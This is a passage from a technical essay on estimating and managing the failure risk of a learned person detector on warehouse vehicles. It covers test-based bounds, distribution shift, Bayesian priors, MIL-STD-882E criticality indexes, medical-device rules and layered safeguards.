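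The warehouse detector is hard to test, even though each vehicle meets a person only about once in nine hours, because the test needs three million encounters that represent the warehouse. One computer could replay that many in about 104 days if each lasts three seconds, but recording them on site would take 300 years. Generating them in a simulator is quick, but the result then depends on how closely the simulated people, shadows and camera noise match the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini expected that as computing became cheaper, the number of tests would matter less and the trustworthiness of the test equipment would matter more.

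Scoring the tests raises a similar problem, because human annotators have to decide whether each recording contains a person, and they make mistakes. If an annotator overlooks the same dim figure that the detector overlooked, the test counts a miss as a success. An operator who wants to verify a miss rate of one in a million therefore needs labels that are wrong much less often than that.

### In what sense software has a failure probability

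Much of a machine's hardware fails at random. Brake pads wear, relays corrode, and two identical relays fail at different times. Software does not wear out, but a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time exactly those circumstances recur. Engineers call this systematic failure. Khlaaf cites the ISO 26262 definition, under which only a change to the design, the documentation or something similar can remove the cause.

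A trained detector also fails systematically. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so the same image normally produces the same output. If it misses a man in a grey coat against a grey door, it will miss him again in an identical picture.

Bishop and colleagues recall software experts arguing, some decades ago, that a failure probability was therefore meaningless. The standard reply is that the randomness comes from the world, because nobody knows in advance which circumstances will make the program fail or when they will arise. For the warehouse, p is the share of encounters that the detector would miss, with each kind of encounter weighted by how often it occurs on that floor. So p depends on the warehouse as well as the detector, and the operator could change it by replacing the lamps or the staff uniforms.

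Some engineers still reject the approach. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, accept that each run of a program either succeeds or fails, but deny that the probability of success is usually the same on every run. One of their examples is a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run, so it works 65,535 times and is then certain to fail. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs without failing until 29 February 2020.

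These examples show that a long clean record can mislead, but not that the probability is meaningless, because in both cases the test left out conditions that real use would include. A test that included leap days as often as they occur in real use would have found the second fault. The objection is stronger as a practical warning. Daniels and Tudor argue that it is very difficult to identify everything in its environment that a program depends on, and a tester who has missed one of those dependencies cannot know that the test was unrepresentative.

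They also reproduce a table from IEC 61508 showing how much failure-free history existing software needs to qualify for each safety integrity level. For SIL 2 in continuous use, the level that matched the warehouse requirement, the table gives 30 million hours at 95% confidence, which ten vehicles would take about 340 years to accumulate. The critics and defenders of software statistics disagree about what a failure rate means, but both accept that testing can't establish a very low one.

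Khlaaf objects to using hardware methods on AI for a different reason. Treating software failures as random does little to uncover the design problems behind them. An operator could use a miss rate of one in 50,000 to estimate how many injuries to expect. But to fix the problem, an engineer would need to know something the rate doesn't show, such as that all the missed people were carrying boxes at chest height.

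### Accuracy per image and failure per encounter

Developers usually report a detector's performance on single images, but the safety requirement concerns encounters, each of which produces many images. Converting a per-image error rate into a per-encounter one requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed across encounters.

Suppose the camera takes ten images a second, a person is in view for three seconds, and the detector finds the person in 99% of images. The vehicle can still stop in time if the detector finds the person in any of the first ten images.

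- If errors in successive images are independent, the detector misses all ten with probability 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. No warehouse would ever see such a failure.
- If the detector either sees a person throughout an encounter or misses them throughout, it fails in one encounter in 100. That is a hundred injuries a year.
- If the braking software is so strict that one missed image anywhere in the three seconds cancels the stop, and errors are independent, the failure rate is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

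The last calculation uses Butler and Finelli's formula for converting a failure probability per input into one for a whole mission. If a system processes ten inputs a second and has to get every one right, keeping its chance of failing in ten hours to one in a billion requires a failure probability of no more than about three in 10¹⁵ per input.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent from one image to the next. A tenth of a second later, the camera captures the same person in the same coat and the same light, so whatever caused the first miss is probably still present. In a more realistic mixture of the two cases, the detector misses scattered images in 999 encounters out of 1,000, which does no harm, and misses the person completely in the remaining one. Accuracy per image could still be 99%, but the fleet would injure ten people a year.

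This also limits what a large collection of test images can prove. A thousand recorded encounters contain 30,000 images, but they count as only 1,000 trials in the bound. A supplier who advertises a test on three million images may have recorded only 100,000 encounters. Even a perfect score would then rule out only miss rates above about one in 33,000.

### No specification to check against

Everything so far, apart from the reliance on images, also applies to conventional software. But designers of conventional software write down what it should do, which partly makes up for the limits of testing. Reviewers can compare the code with that specification, and for small programs they can sometimes prove that the two agree.

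In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the US Navy, Kroll and Berzins (2022) ask what a system can be verified against when it has no explicit specification. Developers specify a learned component's behaviour indirectly, by choosing examples and a training objective. For a person detector, no one has written a rule for which arrangements of pixels count as a person. The examples are finite, and the National Academies conclude that a specification by data will always be incomplete. Safety then depends on the detector behaving sensibly between its examples. It is a plausible assumption, but still an assumption, that a detector that recognises a person standing and a person kneeling will also recognise someone halfway down.

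Mathematical proof offers limited help. Researchers can prove for some networks that small changes to an image's pixels will not change the network's output. According to the National Academies, these methods work on small benchmark problems but cannot yet handle current perception models, which are orders of magnitude larger. This property also matters less in a warehouse than in a security setting, because a dirty lens or low winter sun changes an image in ways that a limit on pixel changes does not describe well.

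The detector's own confidence score doesn't establish how likely it is to fail either. Many detectors attach a number to each output, such as 0.98 for "person". This number looks like a probability, but it is one only after calibration, in which engineers adjust the scores until they match observed frequencies. The National Academies stress that the scores have to match the frequencies in the data the system meets after deployment. The operator doesn't have those data before deployment.

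### Test data that differ from use

The bound of 3/n holds only if the test encounters resemble the real ones. Learning makes this condition harder to meet, because a detector can rely on features that its designers never chose. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as critical evidence of a bear. A warehouse detector could similarly learn to recognise high-visibility vests instead of people if nearly everyone in the training pictures wore one. Test pictures from the same site would contain the same vests, so the detector would score well, and the fault would appear only when someone such as a lorry driver walked in without a vest.

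Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies identify three causes. The training data may not cover all the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, the data may come from a simulator, or the mix of situations may change after deployment. For example, a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital can do worse at a hospital that treats a different mix of patients.

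A change in how often each situation occurs can raise the failure rate even if every situation was in the training data, because training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. The detector misses one crouching person in 10,000. Suppose the operator moves fast-selling goods to the bottom shelves, and the share of encounters with someone crouching rises from one in 200 to one in 20. Even though the detector hasn't changed, those encounters alone now produce five misses per million encounters, which is five times the total allowed.

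Even a long test might not have exposed the weakness. Three million encounters under the old layout would include 15,000 with a crouching person, and the detector would have about a 22% chance of handling all of those correctly.

Kroll and Berzins state that performance in the field is necessarily lower than laboratory estimates, because any data set covers only part of the world. This does not hold in every case, since a test that deliberately included more bad lighting than the warehouse has could underestimate the detector's performance. As a default, however, assuming a drop is safer than assuming the detector will perform as well as it did in the test. The operator still has to find out how large the drop is.

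### People and objects the detector has never seen

A learned component will sometimes encounter things unlike anything in its training data, such as a person carrying a mirror or wearing a costume for a staff party. The National Academies use the term "open worlds" for settings that keep producing such novelties. In an open world, a system can meet something new even within its operational design domain, the stated conditions for which its designers built it.

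One response is to add a second component that recognises unfamiliar input and stops the vehicle. This component usually has to be trained too, and a trained network represents only the aspects of an image that its training task required. If a new object differs from familiar ones in some other respect, the network may represent them the same way and fail to detect that the object is new. More varied training data reduce the problem, but the National Academies find no guarantee that the data cover every way in which something new could differ.

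Novel cases make p hard to estimate because they are both unanticipated and rare. If one encounter in 500,000 involves something the detector has never seen and cannot handle, those cases alone put the failure rate at twice what the warehouse allows. Testers cannot deliberately stage cases they have not thought of, and a random sample of 100,000 encounters has about an 82% chance of containing none.

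### Deliberate attack

A failure probability averages over encounters that arise without regard to the detector's weaknesses, but an attacker looks for those weaknesses. Researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers and similar modifications, and the same trick would work each time someone repeated it. The chance of an attack depends on who wants to carry one out, which ordinary test encounters can't measure, however many are run.

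RobustBench, a public benchmark, measures how image classifiers perform under attack by testing them on images that an adversary has altered within set limits. In 2025, the National Academies reported that researchers had not been able to raise accuracy on it much above 70%. This shows that a model can score well on ordinary images and still fail on a large share of images that someone has changed on purpose. The figure does not estimate p for the warehouse, where few people have a reason to make themselves invisible to a vehicle. If attacks are a realistic concern at a site, the operator needs a separate assessment of them.

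### Retraining

When the detector misses someone, the natural response is to add similar pictures to the training data and retrain it. The new version probably handles that case better, but strictly, the earlier test results apply only to the old version. Daniels and Tudor hold that a claim from statistical testing covers only the software version tested. After any change, testing must start again unless someone can justify keeping the old test data.

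That justification is hard even for conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad repair could do. An engineer can at least see which lines of conventional code changed and work out what they affect. Retraining can change millions of parameters at once, and nobody can tell from them which people the new version will miss.

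Leaving the detector unchanged is not a good answer either, because the National Academies consider it a requirement in an open world to keep collecting new cases and retraining on them. Each retraining, however, reduces the value of the existing evidence for the detector. If the operator retrained every month, each version would handle about 830 encounters before being replaced, and a month without a miss would rule out only miss rates above about one in 280.

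Some evidence from earlier versions still applies after an update, since successive versions have a lot in common and the operator can test each new one on old recordings. Such a test is a useful check that the new version still handles the old cases, but it is weaker evidence about new cases, particularly if developers have used the same recordings for training.

### Combining test results with prior confidence

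The 3/n bound does not account for what the operator knew before the test. The developers chose the data with some care, tried the detector on other sites and fixed the problems they found, so there is reason to believe that p is fairly low. In Bayesian statistics, an expert can use that belief by expressing uncertainty about p as a probability distribution and updating it as results come in.

The distribution is hard to get. Bishop and colleagues note that experts struggle to describe their complete uncertainty and may manage only one statement, such as "I am 99% confident that the miss rate is at most one in 1,000." Their method takes one such statement and assumes the worst about everything else.

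Let y be the claimed limit on p and x the remaining doubt, so that the expert is confident to degree 1 − x that p is at most y. The operator wants the probability of a miss in the next encounter, which is the average of p over the expert's beliefs. This average is highest if p is exactly y whenever the claim is true, and exactly 1 whenever it is false:

worst-case mean = (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

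For x = 0.01 and y = 0.001, the worst-case mean is about 0.011, so the operator has to plan for eleven misses per 1,000 even though the expert was 99% confident in a rate of one per 1,000. Nearly all of this comes from the expert's 1% doubt. If the expert claimed one miss in a million with the same confidence, the worst-case mean would fall only to 0.010001. To meet the warehouse requirement this way, the expert's doubt would have to be below one in a million, however low the claimed miss rate.

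Bishop and colleagues developed the formula to examine an argument they had seen in real safety cases, including the discussions about Sizewell B. Assessors were reasonably confident that the software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000, so they made the weaker claim of fewer than one in 1,000 and treated it as certain. The formula shows that, without other evidence, they would have to be 99.91% sure of the stronger claim to justify this.

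Bishop and colleagues agree that the worst-case bound is too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone. It gives a 1% chance to a detector that misses everybody, which seeing the vehicle brake for one person rules out. The bound improves quickly as the system keeps working without failure, because the worst remaining possibility is a detector that misses enough people to matter but could still have passed every test so far. After 50 successes, that means a miss rate of about one in 50, and the worst-case mean in the example falls from 0.011 to about 0.00107, close to the expert's original figure.

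For the warehouse, the same method requires much less than 300 years of testing. Suppose an expert believes, with some degree of confidence, that the detector misses at most one person in two million. The table shows how many encounters without a miss would bring the worst-case mean down to the required one in a million.

| Prior confidence in 1 in 2,000,000 | Encounters needed without a miss | Time for the fleet |
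| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 7,400 | 9 months |
| 90% | 79,000 | 8 years |
| 50% | 560,000 | 56 years |

These figures concern an average, so they are not directly comparable with the 95% bound, but they show that the time saved comes from the expert's opinion. An operator with a confident expert finishes in nine months and one with a doubtful expert needs half a century, even though the detector performs identically for both. By itself, a run of 7,400 encounters without a miss is compatible with a miss rate of one in 2,500.

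A second objection is that the method is too pessimistic in the long run. However many successes the operator records, the worst-case mean never falls below y, because the method puts all the expert's confidence at that value. Bishop and colleagues offer a remedy for systems that might have no faults. If the expert gives some probability, however small, to p being zero, the bound can become as low as anyone likes after a long enough run without failures. They think this is reasonable for a very simple program with a formal proof behind it. The remedy does not apply to the warehouse detector if, as the National Academies hold, learned perception is never perfect. The expert could instead state a second, lower limit and some confidence in it, but people are known to be poor at judging such extreme probabilities.

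*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for system safety specialists, describes work that used this approach to revisit Kalra and Paddock's problem about driverless cars. The writer considers it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had, since nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions first. Later work by the same group tries to allow for changes to the car or its use, which would help with retraining. Even so, the writer finds that strong claims remain hard to prove and that final confidence depends heavily on initial confidence. For the warehouse detector, that initial confidence would have to come from evidence other than a count of failures, such as how its developers chose the data and checked the design.

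## Judging risk without a failure probability

Evidence about how developers built and checked a component can also guide a decision without being converted into a failure rate. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E and the source of Khlaaf's risk grid, uses this approach for all software. It states that the probability of a single software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data, because most software serves one application. The standard therefore grades how much control the software has over the hardware instead of how likely the software is to fail.

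### Control in place of likelihood

The method starts from a hazard and a description of what the software does. Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation on the new standard, sets it out in four steps:

1. Take a hazard from the list and grade its severity.
2. Grade the software's control over that hazard, from 1 (autonomous) to 5 (no safety impact).
3. Look up both grades in a matrix. The result is a software criticality index, which fixes the level of rigor, meaning the set of analysis and test tasks that the software needs.
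4. Check whether the team has completed those tasks. If it has not, the index determines the risk level. If it has, the team uses the findings to reassess the risk.

In the warehouse, a collision could kill someone, which makes it catastrophic, the worst severity grade, though the FAA reserves that word for two or more deaths. An injury that makes someone miss a day of work would be marginal, two grades lower. The control grade depends on what else could stop the vehicle.

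| Control category | What the software does | A warehouse arrangement that might qualify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, and nothing else can step in to prevent the accident | The detector alone decides when the vehicle brakes |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the hardware, but an independent mechanism has time to step in | A separate laser scanner can also stop the vehicle |
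| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | The vehicle moves only if a second controller agrees, and further safeguards back up both |
| 4. Influential | Gives operators safety information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | The detector maps busy aisles for the route planners |
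| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information | The detector counts parcels |

The matrix then gives the index:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The detector gets an index of 1. Adding a laser scanner would move it to category 2, but the index would stay at 1 because a collision could still kill someone. Slowing the vehicles enough that the worst injury from a collision would keep someone off work for a few days would bring the index to 3, even with the detector in sole control.

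The Department of Defense warns against reading the index as a measure of risk. An index of 1 means the software needs a great deal of analysis before anyone can judge its risk, and the design may turn out to be acceptable.

The control grade also involves more judgement than the table suggests. An operator might claim category 2 because an attendant watches the vehicles on a screen and can stop them. Kroll and Berzins point out that people who supervise automation are often ineffective, because their attention fades and their skills decline without practice. The grade would then depend on an unstated guess about the likelihood that the attendant reacts in time.

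### What happens if the tasks are left undone

An index of 1 requires the team to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to carry out in-depth safety testing. An index of 2 drops the code analysis, 3 also drops the design analysis, and 4 requires only safety testing. The standard gives little guidance on how to do this work. The engineering paper *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) argues that the standard barely defines specific mitigation strategies for each level of risk. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities publish a separate guide to the software tasks, *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018).

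If the team leaves a task incomplete, it must record the software's contribution to risk according to the task's index: High for index 1, Serious for 2, Medium for 3 and Low for 4. The program manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal risk assessment so that someone can accept the risk. Missing evidence therefore counts against the system. In an ordinary risk matrix, an assessor who knows nothing about a likelihood can still enter "rare".

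The warehouse team could analyse the requirement of one miss per million and trace the connection from camera to brakes, but they would learn almost nothing from the code about which people the detector misses. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, a paper on US Navy weapon systems, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) conclude that it would probably be impossible to complete the full set of tasks for a machine-learning function that could cause a catastrophe. One task they mention is modified condition/decision coverage, in which testers show that each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome by itself. A typical neural network contains few written decisions and performs much the same multiplications and additions on every image, so testers could run all of its code with a handful of pictures, none of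 which showed the man in the grey coat.

The method therefore rates the detector's risk as High whether it misses one person in 1,000 or one in a million. An operator can act on that rating, which requires changing the design or finding someone willing to accept a High risk, but a buyer cannot use it to choose between two detectors.

After finishing the tasks, the team has to rate the defects it found. An optional appendix to the standard suggests assuming that the defect takes effect and counting the interlocks (devices that block a dangerous action) and human actions that could still prevent a catastrophic or critical accident. The risk is High with no working interlock, Serious with one independent interlock or human action left, Medium with two, and Low with three. If testing showed that the detector misses people carrying mirrors, the defect would rate High on the present vehicle and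 Serious on one with a laser scanner.

The appendix rates minor accidents more severely than the rest of the standard does. It rates a defect as Serious if the defect can lead directly to a negligible accident, whereas the main risk matrix never rates a negligible accident above Medium, however frequent.

### Assuming that the software fails

Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, manufacturers list the possible consequences and evaluate the risk from those when nobody can estimate the probability of harm. IEC 62304, which covers the development of medical software, as amended in 2015, requires manufacturers to set the probability of a software failure to 1 when they classify the software, and to count only safeguards outside that software.

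The analysis then follows the chain of events after the failure. If an infusion pump's software commands ten times the right dose, a mechanical limit on the flow may prevent the overdose, or the patient may receive it and be harmed. Software belongs in class A if its failure cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if safeguards outside the software keep the risk acceptable. Otherwise it belongs in class B if the worst result is a non-serious injury, and in class C if the worst result is a serious injury or death. The class determines how much design and testing work the manufacturer must do and document.

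For the warehouse, setting p to 1 in the formula N × p × a leaves N × a, where a now covers everything that might still prevent the injury after a miss. With 10,000 encounters a year and a limit of 0.01 injuries, the other safeguards could fail in only one encounter in a million, which is no easier to demonstrate than the original requirement. If fences first cut the encounters to 100 a year, the safeguards could fail in one encounter in 10,000, about the lowest rate that Rushby thinks testing can establish. A conventional scanner that achieved this rate on the warehouse floor would meet the limit without the detector's help.

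Assuming that the detector always fails also avoids the common mistake of multiplying its failure rate by the scanner's as if the two failed independently, when dark clothing may defeat both. With p set to 1, the calculation uses only the scanner's overall failure rate, so it doesn't matter whether the two devices miss the same people. The scanner must still be separate enough that a fault in the detector cannot disable it.

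Assuming that the detector will fail gives a good detector no more credit than a useless one, so halving the miss rate doesn't change the assessment. When severity alone determines the risk, the assumption also does little to distinguish hazards, because nearly any heavy vehicle could kill someone. The team has to define the kinds of failure and assume each in turn. If it considers only missed people, it overlooks the case where the detector reports a person who isn't there and the vehicle brakes hard, throwing its load into the aisle.

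### Using a range

Using a range of values keeps some of what the operator learned from testing, all of which is discarded when p is set to 1. The analyst chooses the lowest and highest plausible values for each input, calculates the risk at both extremes, and compares the results with the criterion. If the whole range of results is below the criterion, the risk is acceptable given those inputs. If the whole range is above it, the operator has to act.

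Suppose that between 8,000 and 12,000 people a year enter a vehicle's path, and that between 20% and 100% of the people the detector misses fail to get out of the way. If the detector misses no one in 3,000 encounters, the 95% upper bound on its miss probability p is one in 1,000. The supplier hopes for one in a million.

lowest: 8,000 × 0.000001 × 0.2 = 0.0016 injuries a year

highest: 12,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 12 injuries a year

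The agreed limit of 0.01 falls inside this range, so the range doesn't settle whether the vehicles are acceptable. It does show that money for better information is best spent on the miss rate. The highest result is 7,500 times the lowest, and uncertainty about the miss rate accounts for a factor of 1,000. Counting crossings more precisely would narrow the range by a factor of only 1.5.

A cautious operator would use the highest estimate, 12 injuries a year, but the actual number could be higher. The 95% bound is sometimes wrong, and the mix of people on the floor may change after the test. The only certain upper limit for p is 1, and using it leads back to the medical rule. Any lower figure relies on the test, and the operator should explain how.

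Ranges are more useful for choosing measures than for declaring a system acceptable. Even if the detector misses only one person in a million, the fence that closes off 99 of every 100 crossings prevents about one injury a century. If one injury in ten is fatal, and preventing a death is worth HSE's £1 million, the fence is worth at least £9,900 over ten years before discounting. A £5,000 fence is justified at every miss rate in the range. A £200,000 fence covers its cost only if the detector misses more than about one person in 50,000, though HSE's bias towards safety would require it at somewhat lower rates too. The operator still doesn't know p, but judging whether it exceeds roughly one in 50,000 is easier than judging whether the detector meets one in a million.

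A broad rating band can also hide the uncertainty. In the Department of Defense's example scale, "remote" covers probabilities from just under one in 1,000 down to one in a million, almost exactly the range for the detector. If the analyst counts per encounter, a catastrophic collision would be remote and its risk Serious for almost any value of p in that range. But the standard also allows a count over the life of one vehicle. A vehicle that meets 1,000 people a year for ten years has about a 1% chance of hitting someone even at one miss per million, which would make the risk High with the same detector in the same warehouse. The standard requires each program to document its numerical definitions of probability, so a reader can at least check which unit the analyst used.

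### Asking experts

An analyst who needs a single figure can ask people who know the technology. In structured expert judgement, several experts receive the same evidence and the same precise question, such as how many of the next million people on this floor the detector would miss. Each gives a central estimate and a range without seeing the others' answers. In some versions, they then discuss their reasons and revise their estimates. The analyst combines the answers using a rule chosen in advance.

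The rule for combining experts' estimates can matter as much as the experts themselves. Suppose three experts estimate the miss rate at one in 1,000, one in 50,000 and one in a million. The ordinary average is about one in 2,900, or 3.4 injuries a year. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about one in 37,000, or 0.27 injuries a year. The ordinary average is better for this purpose because, if each expert is equally likely to be right, it gives the chance of a miss in the next encounter. The most pessimistic estimate dominates this average, as it should. An operator who chose the rule after seeing the estimates could reduce the estimated risk twelvefold without any new evidence.

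The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that weights experts by how well they also answer questions whose true answers the analyst knows. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should. For the detector, the questions could concern earlier models at other warehouses, but those sites have reliable counts only for fairly common misses. An expert who judges rates near one in 1,000 well may judge rates near one in a million poorly, because nobody gets feedback on rates that low. If all the experts have read the same test report, their agreement may also reflect what the report left out.

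### Changes for machine learning

Because the military method needs no failure rate, several groups have tried to extend it to learned components. The standard has changed little. The Department of Defense issued Change 1 in September 2023 to add its policy on reducing harm to civilians. A year later, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical group had identified 62 gaps in the standard. The working group responsible for the standard could still recommend revising it, cancelling it or adopting a civilian one. A revision F would need the Defense Standardization Council's approval.

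GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists that version as active and most current, and revision F does not appear to have been published by mid-2026. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a 2024 briefing from the safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command, includes machine learning among the topics planned for revision F.

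Nagy and Sivapragasam tried the existing method on an invented system in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient, recognise that person by camera, and must not deliver to anyone else. They found that the grades for severity and control, and the resulting index, worked as well for learned functions as for ordinary software, but that difficulties arose with the tasks.

Their first addition is a test of whether a function needs special treatment. It scores a point if developers built it from approximations such as simulated data, and another if the training data are only a sample of what the function could meet in use. The warehouse detector scores at least one point, because no collection of pictures contains everyone who might walk in. A score of one or more leads to further questions in the hazard analysis, which the team records in three extra columns:

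- which algorithm the developers chose, and whether they have enough training data for it
- whether conventional code could do the job instead
- whether the function has to act without a person or a conventional device checking it

They also add questions about the training data and corrupted input. For example, if a faulty cable could put stripes across the camera image, the developers must say whether the training pictures include stripes and whether those stripes resemble the real ones.

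None of these answers produces a risk level. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that, without new analysis techniques, the most effective way to gain confidence is to make the learned function less important to safety. For software that controls dangerous hardware and could cause a catastrophe, the best available grade is category 3, with an index of 2. At that grade the team no longer has to analyse the code, but it must still analyse the design. Among the questions they leave unresolved is what a design analysis would mean when the developer has only a limited understanding of how the network works.

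The Army office has begun a wider revision of its software safety regulation. According to Mutuel, the update would adapt the grades for severity and control, the choice of rigor tasks, the treatment of defects and the final risk assessment. The office also supplements the military method with system-theoretic process analysis, which covers unsafe commands as well as broken parts. Analysts define the losses to prevent, draw the system as controllers and controlled processes, find the commands that could be unsafe, and work out how each could arise.

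A command can be unsafe in four ways. The warehouse vehicle may fail to brake for a person, brake when it shouldn't with a forklift close behind, brake too late, or release the brakes before the person has moved away. In the forklift case, every component may have worked as designed, so even an accurate failure rate for the detector would not include this case. The analysis yields requirements and test cases but no likelihoods, and Mutuel calls such methods an avenue rather than a complete solution.

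Khlaaf also recommends building on the military standard, but has developers first define the operational design domain and then assess hazards only within it. For the detector, the domain might specify an indoor floor, a minimum light level, a clean lens and a maximum speed. Defining the domain keeps the list of hazards manageable and shows when the vehicle has left the conditions that the assessment covered. It doesn't provide the missing likelihood, so someone still has to choose a likelihood grade, using the kind of evidence that an expert estimate would use. Khlaaf, for example, grades the likelihood of biased text as "occasional", which covers one in 1,000 to one in ten.

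### Completed tasks and failure rates

A team can complete every task and still not know how often its software will fail. Two programs with the same index and the same completed tasks may have failure rates that differ by a factor of a thousand. The Department of Defense says only that the tasks increase confidence that the software will perform as specified and reduce the number of contributors to hazards.

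The case for rigor is that software failures have causes that can be found and corrected. Suppose a reviewer finds that the vehicle loses a brake command whenever two messages arrive at the same instant. Correcting the code permanently ends those failures and makes the vehicle safer, however often they occurred, provided the correction introduces no new fault. This is a sound argument for doing the tasks, but it doesn't establish that the software is safe enough to meet a risk acceptance criterion.

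For written code, experience fills part of that gap. Aviation has decades of service records for software developed under fixed sets of tasks. Regulators at Sizewell B relied on evidence about how the developers had worked, and such evidence can also supply the initial confidence that a Bayesian calculation needs.

The same argument covers the conventional code around the detector, including the code that sends the brake command. It is weaker for the learned behaviour, which has no written specification and no line of code responsible for a miss. The nearest equivalent tasks involve the data, such as counting the training pictures that show people crouching, having a second annotator check the labels, and keeping the test recordings apart from the training set. Data tasks can also remove causes of failure. If only 40 of 200,000 pictures show someone crouching, adding 5,000 more such pictures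 will probably reduce misses of crouching people. But the team cannot trace the repair as it could in code, and retraining may create misses elsewhere. A data review is also less complete than a review of a whole program, because nobody can inspect the situations that are missing from the data set.

Data tasks also lack a long service record, which matters when a program wants to substitute them for code analysis. The Department of Defense lets programs tailor its matrix with formal approval, but the tailored tasks should meet or exceed the original ones. Whoever approves the change has to decide whether reviewing 200,000 pictures is equivalent to reviewing the code. If they decide it is, the detector no longer receives the automatic High rating and the team can reassess its risk, even though the detector misses exactly the same people as before. The objection about effort is then hard to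 answer unless the team can show that the data review found and corrected a problem.

Kroll and Berzins also describe applying rigor to limits around the learned component. If engineers can establish that every behaviour within certain bounds is safe, they don't have to predict which one the component will produce. In the warehouse, a few lines of conventional code could hold the vehicle to walking pace wherever people may cross, whatever the detector reports, and a team could complete all the index 1 tasks on that code. Kroll and Berzins caution that such guarantees depend on assumptions that are hard to validate and may not stay true. This one assumes that a loaded vehicle at walking pace cannot seriously hurt anyone, which might be true on an open floor but not for someone caught against a shelf.

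## Mitigation by reducing dependence on the learned component

Limiting a machine to walking pace protects people however often its detector fails, because the limit doesn't rely on the detector. Measures like this suit an operator who cannot find out the failure rate, and most already rank high in safety engineers' order of preference for risk controls.

ISO and IEC repeat the order from Guide 51 in TR 5469, their technical report on AI in safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The American military standard, MIL-STD-882E, divides the ranks below design changes more finely, into safety devices, then warning devices, and then signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

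| Kind of measure | Warehouse example | What has to go right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design change | Route the vehicles away from the picking aisles | The layout stays as built |
| Protective device | A laser scanner that stops the vehicle when anything comes close | The scanner and the brakes work |
| Warning | A beeper on each vehicle | People hear it, understand it and have time to move |
| Procedure and training | A rule against walking in the vehicle lane | Everyone knows the rule and keeps it, including a lorry driver on a first visit |

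The order is only a default, but an unknown failure rate strengthens the case for it. If rerouting removes nine of every ten encounters and the rest are a typical mix, expected injuries fall tenfold whether the detector misses one person in 1,000 or one in a million. A camera over the aisle can confirm the drop in encounters within weeks. A supplier might promise the same tenfold improvement from a better detector, but if the old one missed one person in a million, confirming the improvement would take 3,000 years of encounters.

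A warning can depend on the detector without anyone noticing. If the vehicle beeps only when the detector reports a person, it stays silent when the detector misses someone, which is when that person needs the warning. A beeper that sounds whenever the vehicle moves avoids this problem, though people who hear it all day may stop paying attention to it.

### Multiplying two failure rates

Once the operator fits the laser scanner, an injury requires a person in the vehicle's path, a miss by the detector and a failure of the scanner:

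injuries per year = N × p × b

Here b is the chance that the scanner fails in an encounter that the detector has missed. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) explains that engineers in the process industries use the same multiplication in layers of protection analysis. They multiply the frequency of the event that starts an accident by the failure probability of each layer of protection. The layers must be independent of each other and of the starting event, a condition that Jahanian notes is not always easy to meet.

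With 10,000 encounters a year, a detector that misses one person in 1,000 and an independent scanner that fails equally often, the fleet just meets its limit:

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.01 injuries a year

Showing with 95% confidence that a device's failure rate is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 representative encounters without a failure. One run of under four months can test both devices if the operator logs each separately, and the two bounds then hold together with at least 90% confidence. Four months of testing would therefore seem to support a claim that took 300 years to test when the detector worked alone.

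The saving comes entirely from assuming independence. The test measures how often the scanner fails across all encounters, whereas b concerns only the encounters the detector missed. Measuring b directly would take about 3,000 detector misses without a scanner failure. At one miss per 1,000 encounters, that means three million encounters, or 300 years again.

| How the scanner behaves when the detector misses someone | b | Injuries per year |
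| --- | --- | --- |
| It fails independently, once in 1,000 times | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| One miss in 100 has a cause that also defeats the scanner | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| It fails in one miss out of ten | 0.1 | 1 |
| It always fails too | 1 | 10 |

The operator can speed up the measurement by staging encounters that defeat the detector, such as a man in a grey coat against a grey door, and checking whether the scanner stops the vehicle. This covers only known causes of failure. A more cautious operator gives the detector no credit, as under the medical rule, so the scanner alone must meet the one-in-a-million requirement.

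### Why different devices miss the same people

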